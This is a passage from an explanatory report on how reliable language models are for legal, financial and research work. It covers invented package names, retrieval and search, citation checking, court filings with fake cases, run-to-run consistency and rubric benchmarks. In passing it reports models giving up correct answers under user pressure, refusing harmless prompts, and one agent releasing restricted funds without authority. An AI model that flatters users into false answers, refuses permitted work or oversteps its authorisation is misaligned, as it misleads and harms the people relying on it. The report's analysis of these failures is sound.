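| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented package names of the five models per package mentioned but the lowest per response, largely because it refused or returned no usable code almost a third of the time. About 3.1% of its remaining responses contained an invented name, compared with 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

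These numbers are about a fifth lower than the ones Churilov first published. The earlier versions used out-of-date package lists and counted some valid code as hallucinated. In Python, the name used in the code can differ from the name of the package to install, and the old method marked many such names as hallucinations. Marking mistakes therefore produced a good share of the apparent errors, even though the question was simply whether a package exists.

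Progress on this task has been slower than on AA-Omniscience. In the 2024 experiment, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59%. The best of Churilov's five did no better than GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five that anyone can download, is now level with the commercial models, whereas open models averaged 21.7% in 2024. Newer models may do better. None of the five was among the strongest available by December 2026, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning to save money.

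Across the five models, 2.3–3.1% of package mentions were invented on the two groups of Stack Overflow questions, compared with 4.8–5.4% on the two groups of prompts written by a language model. Neither range clearly represents everyday use. The Stack Overflow questions may resemble the models' training text more closely, and all the prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them.

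Different models also make some of the same mistakes. All five models invented the same 104 package names, and 54 of those differ by one character from a package in the registries. Five models guessing at an unknown birthday would rarely agree, so these models probably share misleading training text or apply the same naming conventions to packages that don't follow them. A programmer who checks one model's suggestion by asking another could therefore get the same wrong name from both.

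Most of these errors only cause a failed installation, but some are dangerous. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names the models invented, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that had once carried malware and that the registries had since removed. The test only checks whether a package exists, so it doesn't count a real package that is wrong for the job as an error.

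## Do search, supplied documents and checking make answers reliable?

A lawyer who doesn't want to rely on a model's memory can let it search, give it the documents, or have someone check what it writes. Each of these removes some errors but not all. In HalluHard, a benchmark of difficult questions on law, medicine, research and programming, web search cut the failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60% to 30%. In many of the remaining failures, the model cited a real source that did not support its claim, which is harder to spot than an invented source.

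### How retrieval works and where it goes wrong

Retrieval means finding relevant text and giving it to the model before it answers. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software cuts a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts each question in the same way, picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages, ideally with citations. With web search, the model usually writes its own queries and a search engine picks the pages.

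This can go wrong in several ways. For example, the software may find the wrong source. A question about Rosemary Smith's state pension could bring up a ruling about a federal one, because documents about the two use nearly the same words.

The source may also be out of date. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held in *McCarty v. McCarty* that states could not divide military retirement pay as community property, and the next year Congress passed a law allowing it. A system that found the ruling but not the law would give a wrong answer based on a real Supreme Court decision.

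A model may misread even the right source. It could mistake the losing side's argument for the court's decision, or miss an exception because the software that divided the source put it in a different passage. It may also write part of the answer from memory and cite a real judgment that doesn't support it. A lawyer won't notice this error by checking only that the judgment exists.

### Real citations, unsupported claims

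*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a test that catches unsupported citations as well as invented ones. It has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. One legal question concerns a mechanic on trial for assaulting a nurse. The night before the crime, he told someone that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the model must say whether that person may testify about it. A second language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, for three rounds in all. The instructions tell the model being tested to cite sources for its factual claims.

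To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 starting questions from each of the three non-programming sets and sampled up to five claims from each answer. An automated judge based on GPT-5-mini looked up each cited source, opening web pages and PDFs where necessary. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist as cited or did not support the claim. In one example, a model's answer described SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but it says the answers should not change over time.

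For programming, the judge marked whole responses. A response failed if it included a package, function or similar element that does not exist.

| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
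| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search reduced failures in six of the eight comparisons, often by a lot. Failures rose by 2 points for GPT-5.2 on law and 3 points for Opus on programming, increases small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2's failure rate on law varied by more than that when Fan and colleagues changed only how much reasoning it did. So search clearly helped both models with research and medicine. It also helped Opus with law and GPT-5.2 with programming, but made no clear difference in the other two comparisons.

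On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Source missing or wrongly cited | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the bad references in both models. It removed about two-thirds of Opus's unsupported claims but less than a third of GPT-5.2's. One reason unsupported claims remained is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. The models could find a paper's title and perhaps a summary, but not the details they went on to describe.

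Part of Claude's lead may also come from citing sources that are easier to read. It cited encyclopedias and similar works much more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers. A lawyer may still prefer a model that cites the judgment itself, even if the model sometimes misreports it, because she can read the judgment and correct the error.

A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a failure, so a 30% failure rate does not mean that 30% of the claims were false. This rule is reasonable for professional work, where a reader needs to trace the claim, but it makes the figures look worse than an ordinary error rate, especially for models without search, which had to produce their references from memory. The two models are also about a year old. Without search or extra reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a failure rate of 58.8%, against 71.8% for GPT-5, so the best models of late 2026 would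 probably do better again.

Error rates depend just as much on the questions asked. FActScore, an older test, breaks long answers into separate facts and checks each one. GPT-5's reasoning version got 3.7% of these facts wrong without search and 1.0% with it, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Fan and colleagues argue that older tests of long answers tend to use topics that the web covers thoroughly. Anyone who quotes an error rate "with search" therefore needs to say what the model was searching for.

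Longer conversations can make answers less reliable. In the tasks that required citations, failures became more common in later rounds, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer appeared again later. The model's earlier answers remain part of the conversation, and it builds on them. In programming tasks, failures became less common in later rounds, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

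A model with a search tool also has to recognise when it needs to search. Fan and colleagues gave models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and some about invented ones. The models often answered that they didn't know about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure real ones. The *HalluHard* website calls this a "dangerous middle zone", where a question seems answerable and the model fills in the most likely details. Questions about minor local court rulings would carry the same risk.

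### When the user supplies the document

Supplying the document avoids the risk of finding the wrong one, but the model still has to read it correctly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests this separately from memory and search. Its grounding test gives the model a document and a request, then checks whether the document supports the model's long answer throughout. In the original version, according to The Decoder, the documents came from fields such as finance, medicine and law and ran to about 20,000 words. The tasks were summarising, answering questions and rewording, and the designers excluded any that needed expert knowledge or mathematics. The current version uses better automated judges.

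These are the accuracy scores for six of the 15 models, with margins of error of 1.5 to 3.3 points:

| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |
| o4-mini | 20.5% | 66.2% | 29.3% |

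Across all 15 models, scores ranged from 16% to 76% from memory, but only from 60% to 84% with search. A model that knows little can do nearly as well as one that knows a lot if both can look things up. The columns use different questions, so the difference between two of them does not measure how much search helps.

Answering from a supplied document seems to be a separate skill from recalling facts or searching for them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor from memory and 20 points higher with search, but 5 points lower on supplied documents, a drop larger than the margins of error. The model o4-mini did fairly well with search but gave an acceptable answer from a supplied document less than a third of the time. A firm that wants a model to review contracts should therefore test it on contracts, regardless of its general knowledge score.

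The test marks whole responses, so a single unsupported statement can fail a long answer. This means that a score of 69%, which may seem low when the model has been given the answer, is possible even if nearly all of its statements are supported. Suppose each answer contains 20 statements, and each statement has a 98.2% chance of being supported by the document, independently of the others. About 69% of answers would then be free of unsupported statements. The other 31% would contain at least one, although fewer than 2% of all statements would be unsupported. The 31% figure matters more to a lawyer who signs the whole document.

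### Do curated sources solve the problem?

Vendors of professional software say the open web is the main danger and that using a carefully maintained collection removes that danger. The first Thomson Reuters principle, for example, requires substantive answers to come from curated sources. The best evidence for this view comes from political fact-checking.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues with 15 models and more than 6,000 claims that the website PolitiFact had already checked. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given each claim. The researchers scored them with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, it combines how often the model was right when it chose that rating with how often the model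 chose that rating when PolitiFact had. It averages the six results, so rare ratings count as much as common ones.

Without search or supplied documents, the models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's had trouble finding useful pages. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the models the most relevant summaries with each claim. The best system reached 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries.

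DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is access to the right information, rather than how models reason about it. Their experiment supports this for short summaries of the relevant fact-check. But the summaries were of articles by the same organisation whose ratings the models had to predict, so for most claims, the right summary would have given the model most of the answer. Lawyers can rarely find a ready-made answer in a database, and more often need the model to read several long judgments and work out how they apply to a client. The FACTS results show that models still make mistakes when they have the right document, so access can't be the only limitation.

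Tests of legal research tools address the vendors' claim more directly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated 17–33% of the time. The tools were built for lawyers and used retrieval. The library also cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, on the same point.

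The tools have had time to improve since then, so 17–33% may be too high for today's versions. The result still shows that retrieval from legal sources does not prevent hallucination by itself. It is less clear how much curation helps. Fan and colleagues took most of HalluHard's legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' set, and the two general-purpose models with open web search failed on 33% and 36% of claims. These figures are not comparable with the legal tools' range, because HalluHard used follow-up questions and marked individual claims with their citations. A fair test of the vendors' claim would give one model the same questions twice, once with the open web and once with the curated collection, and mark both sets of answers the same way.

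Curation should help most with unreliable publishers and, if the editors keep the collection current, with superseded law. It does much less to stop a model from misreading a judgment. Even a curated database can contain citations to invented cases, since a genuine ruling may quote one that a lawyer relied on. The UNC Law Library's note is mainly about how legal databases should represent such citations.

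### What a check removes

If retrieval leaves errors, someone can look for them before the client sees the answer. Let e be the share of statements that are wrong, and let d be the share of those errors that a check catches. If the checker corrects every error it catches and adds none of its own, the remaining share is

e(1 − d)

Suppose 3% of statements are wrong and a check catches 90% of the errors. Out of 1,000 statements, 30 are wrong, the check catches 27, and 3 remain, an error rate of 0.3%. A second check that also catches 90% would lower the rate to 0.03% if its misses were unrelated to those of the first.

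The result is much worse if the checker makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose the checker would also make 10 of the model's 30 errors, and so passes all 10. If it catches 90% of the other 20, it misses 2, so 12 errors remain. The remaining share is 1.2%, four times as high as before. Adding a second checker that makes the same mistakes would hardly help, because it would pass the same 10 errors and the share could not fall below 1%.

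More generally, if the checker shares a fraction s of the model's errors, the remaining share is

e[s + (1 − s)(1 − d)]

where d is now the share caught among the other errors. For a small s, the formula gives nearly the original result. For a large s, even a perfect d achieves little.

Language models share mistakes, as the invented package names in Churilov's test showed. Asking one model to check another therefore catches fewer errors than the simple formula predicts, and asking the same model twice probably catches fewer still. A source outside the models, such as the package registry or the text of a judgment, does not share their mistakes. That is the main reason to require a source for each claim, even when the model could have answered correctly without one.

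A checker can also raise false alarms. If the checker in the first example wrongly flags 5% of the 970 correct statements, it produces about 49 false alarms along with the 27 real errors it catches, so nearly two-thirds of its flags are mistaken. Someone then has to sort through the flags. If the system instead deletes every flagged statement, the client loses about 49 correct ones.

### How well do checkers do?

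Fan and colleagues compared three automated judges with two postgraduate students, who examined more than 120 claims in ten answers to research questions. The HalluHard judge matched the students' consensus 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct, but only 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. For the other two judges, agreement was 94–98% on references and 82–85% on support. Automated checking therefore seems better at catching invented sources than at catching real sources that don't support the claim.

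The judge's rate of agreement with the students does not determine d, the share of errors it catches. Suppose 60 of 120 claims are unsupported and the judge disagrees with the students on 15. If all 15 are errors the judge missed, it caught 45 of the 60, or 75%. If all 15 are false alarms, it caught all 60. A firm could measure d directly by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many the checker finds, provided the planted errors resemble the ones the model makes.

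The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of decisions about references and 92.5% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. Even careful readers with the source open therefore disagreed about support in roughly one in 13 cases. They needed around ten hours for the ten answers, partly because they had to understand the papers first. At several minutes per claim, checking a legal memo with 40 cited claims to the same standard could take hours.

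This is close to the best case for human checking, because the students knew they were looking for errors and had time to read. A professional working to a deadline has less time, and the draft is mostly right. If she has found nothing wrong in the last fifty answers, she has less reason to open the sources for the next one, so d may fall as the model improves. Suppose a better model reduces e from 3% to 1%, but its user checks less carefully and d falls from 90% to 60%. The share of answers with errors left after checking then rises from 0.3% to 0.4%.

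### Invented citations in court

When checking fails, material invented by AI can end up in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has compiled *AI Hallucination Cases* since April 2023. It lists legal decisions in which AI produced invented material, typically fake citations. It includes cases where the court found or implied that a party relied on such material, and a few with unconfirmed allegations of AI use.

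By June 2026 it had 1,600 entries from 35 countries, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The United States had 1,116 of them, followed by Canada with 173 and Australia with 74. The entries also include invented quotations, plagiarised arguments and outdated advice. On 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

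These cases show that lawyers and other litigants sometimes file AI output without checking that the cases it cites exist, but not how often this happens. Calculating the error rate would require the total number of AI-assisted filings, which Charlotin does not track. The 2,184 cases would be about 2% of 100,000 such filings, or about 0.02% of 10 million.

The numerator is incomplete as well. The list depends partly on public contributions and can include only errors that a court noticed and discussed in a decision. If a lawyer cites a real case for something it doesn't say, the other side may argue about its meaning without anyone suspecting that a machine made the error. The list also doesn't measure the model's error rate e, because lawyers remove some invented citations before filing. At most, the count reflects the error rate that remains after checking, multiplied by the number of filings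 and by the chance that a court notices an error and someone reports it.

For the same reason, the increase of more than a third between June and October doesn't show that models are getting worse. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled while the share containing an invented citation halved, the count would rise by half. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become more alert to the problem.

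Courts make the people who file documents responsible for checking them. In US federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports her legal contentions. Some rules are now more specific. A 2026 change to one state's court rules, quoted by UNC Law Library, requires filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that invented citations waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and may harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions.

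A lawyer can quickly confirm in a legal database that a case exists, but she has to read it to check that it supports her argument. HalluHard suggests that once a model can search, most of its remaining errors are citations to real sources that don't support the claims made. A lawyer who confirms only that her citations are real would avoid the most common kind of entry in Charlotin's list, but she could still mislead the court about what those cases decided.

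## Do models give the same answer every time, and do they agree with each other?

Current models don't always give the same answer when asked again, and they often disagree with each other, but even the best ones get some questions wrong every time. A lawyer who asks the model again, or asks a different one, may therefore miss errors that reading every cited judgment would catch, though reading takes longer. Asking again exposes an error only if the answer changes, and a second model doesn't help with mistakes that both models make.

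### Right once and right every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are correct. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its pass^4 is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. Its pass@4 is 1 − 0.02⁴, or almost 100%, since all four attempts would fail in only about one of every six million sets of four.

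Pass@k suits work where a right answer is easy to recognise, such as a proof that a computer can check. A firm that asks a model the same question for four clients cares more about pass^k, because each client relies on a single answer.

The 92% figure assumes that errors are random. Suppose a model always answers the same 98 of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other two wrong. Its accuracy and its pass^4 are then both 98%. This model is more consistent, but its errors are harder to catch because asking again produces the same wrong answer.

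### Sixteen tries at easy tasks

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on tasks that most people find easy. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, wrote 136 families of four prompts. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change names, word order or layout but require the same skill. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Others ask the model to reorder a string of letters or follow a formatting rule.

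Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without search or other tools. They then calculated pass^4, the chance that four of the six runs, picked at random, would all be correct. If a model got five of the six right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs exclude the wrong one, so its pass^4 for that prompt is one-third. Multiplying the pass^4 scores of the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 tries succeed.

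| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four tries at the same prompt | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
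| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 tries right in 85.8% of families. The last column is a harsh measure, since one slip in 16 fails the whole family, and its margins of error run from about 4 to 8 points. Still, it separates models that look alike on a single try. Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29 points behind in the last. Refusals of harmless prompts account for 4.4 points of the 29-point gap.

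GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of prompts right on a single try, 97.5% right on all four tries and 92.4% right on all 16. If its errors had been random, the four-try and 16-try figures would have been about 91.5% and 70%. It must therefore have failed a few prompts nearly every time and passed almost all the others nearly every time, so asking it again would rarely have exposed a mistake. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was far more erratic, getting 84% of prompts right at least once in four tries but only 53% right all four times. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from prompts that a model failed on every run, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

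Changing the wording exposed more errors than repeating the prompt did, at least for the best models. Among the top 12 models, when a family had any failures, they were usually confined to one of its four prompts. A model that answered one version of a question correctly could therefore still fail a close variant.

Mistakes in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share comes from a language model's classification of the errors, though a second model's classification gave 72%. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with symbols. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for all 16 tries rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Some models hardly gained at all, and Gemini 4 Neon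 did as well at low effort as at its highest setting.

Four people also tried the original prompt of each family with only pen and paper, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. Twelve of the 18 models did better on a single try. This comparison is rough because the researchers kept only families whose original prompt at least three of the four people had solved, and only prompts that some model had failed. The four people didn't repeat the prompts or try the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%.

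### Easy tasks and professional advice

These scores don't estimate how often a model gives correct legal or medical advice, because the tasks need hardly any specialist knowledge and more than half of the task families include pictures. On the text-only families, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% for all 16 tries. Knowledge and consistency on easy tasks also seem to be fairly separate abilities, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads the AA-Omniscience knowledge test but came ninth here.

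Some of the failures would still matter in an office. Lawyers and auditors work with charts and scanned documents, which a model has to read as images. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed. It could make the same mistake with a client whose case differs from a textbook example by one fact.

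Small failure rates add up over the statements in a long answer. They also add up when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in many steps. Kelly and colleagues report that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that, on several agent benchmarks, consistency between runs and robustness to small changes had improved more slowly than average accuracy. A firm that switches to a more accurate agent should therefore not assume that its dependability has improved as much, and should run the same task several times to find out.

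### Answers that change from day to day

The correct answer to a question about benefits or voting rules can change, unlike the answer to a puzzle about coffee mugs. When a model changes its answer to such a question, the new answer may be a correction.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) is the first report from a benchmark that tracks chatbots' answers over time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For this report, its staff marked the answers to 22 questions by hand, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They marked the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently.

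The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive ones. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Other errors could be consistent. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A chatbot that quoted last year's benefit rate every day for ten weeks would pass a consistency test while giving its user the wrong amount to claim.

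In an earlier trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about false claims just before publishing a fact check and again afterwards, to see what happened when new evidence appeared. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. This is a count, not an error rate, and the claims had already misled people.

Many answers improved once the models could find a fact check online. But some errors remained, and Grok replaced one with another. It first attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check appeared, it dropped the quotation but said he was not the mayor.

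Google objected that the trial had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also said the trial had not tested the usual ChatGPT product. These are fair reasons not to treat the results as a measure of what most users see. But Google retested the claims after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when many of the fact checks were already online. The retest therefore doesn't show how the website would have answered before they were published.

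### Answers that change under pressure

A user can also change an answer by arguing. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, picked questions that a model had answered correctly when they were worded two different ways. They then argued for a specific false answer for up to four turns, starting by contradicting the model and ending with an appeal to authority. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, adopted the false answer on 300 of 313 questions. The somewhat larger Qwen 3.5 9B did so on 159 of 287.

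The models may still have been able to give the correct answer after failing. In a follow-up with 46 of Llama's failures, it answered only 16 correctly when the whole argument remained in the conversation, but 42 when the earlier conversation contained just the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. Removing the argument made no such clear difference for the other models tested.

These models are much smaller than the ones a law firm would probably use, but other research has found the same problem. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports that, in research backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models eventually agreed with false claims about the climate when users challenged them. This doesn't show how often an ordinary user would talk a model out of a correct answer. Still, a lawyer who doubts an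 answer would do better to ask again in a new conversation, without suggesting what she expects to hear.

### Five models and 997 claims

Different models often disagree about the same claim. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study by the fact-checking platform Lenz with collaborators at Bocconi University and the American College of Sofia, gave five models 1,000 claims that users had recently submitted to the platform. All five could search the web: Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had to rate every claim as True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False, with no option to abstain. An older Claude model replaced Fable 5 on the 145 claims where Fable 5 failed to give a usable verdict.

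On the 997 claims with five usable verdicts, the models were unanimous on 37% and failed to reach consensus on 63%. The disagreements varied greatly in size:

| Largest gap between any two verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 37% |
| One category, such as True and Mostly True | 400 | 40% |
| Two categories, such as True and Mixed | 123 | 12% |
| Three categories, such as True and Mostly False | 75 | 8% |
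| True and False | 34 | 3% |

If each claim has exactly one right verdict, at least one model was wrong on each of the 632 claims without consensus. There was at least one wrong verdict where one model dissented, at least two where two dissented, and at least three where there was no majority. That makes at least 1,130 wrong verdicts out of 4,985, or a little over one in five. The 63% figure is the share of claims with any disagreement, so it is not the models' error rate.

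Even that minimum holds only if the categories have sharp boundaries, which they don't. One model may call a claim True and another Mostly True because they weigh a small omission differently, and both verdicts may be defensible. This could explain many of the 400 claims with a gap of one category. Larger gaps are harder to justify, but a vague claim can produce them too. Gemini rated "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world" True, GPT and Sonar rated it False, and the other two models rated it Mostly True. The right verdict depends on what "illegal" means, because a country can refuse to recognise slavery in law without making it a crime.

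Lenz is a fact-checking company, so it has a commercial interest in people distrusting a single chatbot's verdict. It has published its data and code, so others can check the counts. A more basic limitation is that each model judged each claim only once, so some of the disagreement between models may come from variation in each model's own answers from run to run.

The models' confidence ratings predicted disagreement better together than individually. The models gave 76% of their verdicts a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10, so a high rating from one model meant little. But when all five gave at least a 9, as they did on 451 claims, their verdicts were two or more categories apart only 3% of the time, compared with 54% when at least one model gave 6 or less. A firm could use a low rating from any of several models as a signal to research the question properly.

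### Equal scores, different answers

Models with the same accuracy can disagree often. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. They never disagree if they give the same wrong answers to the same 20 questions, but they disagree on 40 if they miss entirely different ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* cites Yang and Wang (2026), who found that leading models of similar accuracy gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions on two reasoning benchmarks.

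Those benchmarks are multiple-choice tests with one correct option per question, so when two models disagree, at least one is wrong. The share of questions on which they disagree therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If they disagree on 38% of questions, their average error rate is at least 19%.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, because two models could agree every time and always be wrong. Churilov's five models invented some of the same package names, and in one family of spatial puzzles from *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. When Full Fact asked its five models about a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane, three said it was real, so the majority answer would have been wrong.

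## How do models do on legal, financial and medical work?

The best models of late 2026 get most of the details of a professional task right, but seldom all of them. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, the top scorer on the 120 legal tasks in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, met 94% of the graders' criteria but earned full credit on only about a fifth of the tasks. Tests in accounting and banking show a similar gap. Many of the faults are omissions, formatting errors or poor judgement, so the headline scores are a poor guide to how often a model states something false.

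### Why perfect scores are so rare

Most of these tests use a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that experts write for each task. One criterion might be that a memo identifies a certain contract clause, and another that a total comes to $23,500. A model's score can be the average share of criteria it meets, or the share of tasks on which it meets every one.

Suppose a deliverable (the document or spreadsheet that the client would receive) has 30 criteria, and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the model improves to 98% on each criterion, its chance of a perfect deliverable rises to about 55%. The number of criteria matters just as much:

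| Chance of meeting each criterion | All of 3 criteria | All of 30 criteria | All of 150 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 4% | almost 0% |
| 98% | 94% | 55% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 86% | 47% |

Real criteria aren't independent, because one overlooked document can make a model miss several at once. Suppose a model produces 100 deliverables with 30 criteria each and meets 90% of the 3,000 criteria. If the 300 misses are spread evenly, with three in each deliverable, none is perfect. If they all fall in ten deliverables, the other 90 are perfect. An average score therefore can't show how many deliverables a client could use as they are.

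An all-or-nothing score does show that, if the criteria are good. But it doesn't show how much work a reviewer would need to do on the rest, since missing one criterion and missing twenty both count as failure.

### Closing the books

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 160 tasks written by 42 accounting experts and set in ten invented companies at the end of a month. The benchmark comes from the finance software company Ramp and from Mercor, which sells expert-written data to AI developers. The model gets a short request, such as reconciling two accounts, and has to find the relevant files itself, seven or eight on average. Nine models tried each task eight times.

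Claude Fable 5 had the highest average, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. On the strictest measure, meeting every criterion on all eight attempts, no model exceeded 2.6%, or about 4 of the 160 tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 did best at meeting every criterion at least once in eight attempts, but did so on only 21.5% of tasks. For 93 tasks, none of the nine models met every criterion on any attempt.

Those failures were spread unevenly across tasks. Half the tasks have ten criteria or fewer. A model with a 53% chance of meeting each criterion, which was Muse Spark's average, would meet all ten about once in 600 attempts if its misses were independent. Muse Spark did far better than that on some tasks, which suggests its misses were concentrated in others.

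One task from the public practice set shows how a model can do much of the work and still miss the main error. A law firm had paid $23,500 to contract lawyers on a client's case and mistakenly recorded the money as an ordinary expense instead of an advance to the client, which is an asset. Muse Spark was asked to check the client advances. It found that the two sets of records agreed, both at zero, corrected a $2,950 labelling mistake, and concluded that the accounts needed no dollar adjustment. But neither balance included the $23,500. Muse Spark had found the lawyers' bills but hadn't opened the document that settled how to treat them. It met 11 of the task's 24 criteria.

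More often, the top models found the right documents and then reasoned badly about them. Benchek and colleagues used a language model to classify 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Faulty reasoning accounted for 59–79% of each model's failures, and none involved the use of tools. In one case, Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money, although the report gave no authority to do so.

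Scores have risen since July. Gemini 4 Argon now leads with 71.5% and Fable 5.2 has 70.4%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The current version has 100 tasks and averages four attempts instead of the original three, so the change of tasks may explain part of the rise. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

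The benchmark is harder than a random sample of bookkeeping tasks, because Mercor selected tasks on which three earlier models had scored poorly. It is also narrower than an accountant's job, since it leaves out tax, audit and any task in which a sensible accountant would ask a question before continuing. Mercor benefits commercially if developers conclude that their models need more accounting data, though it has published a practice company with its tasks and rubrics.

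### Bankers' spreadsheets and slides

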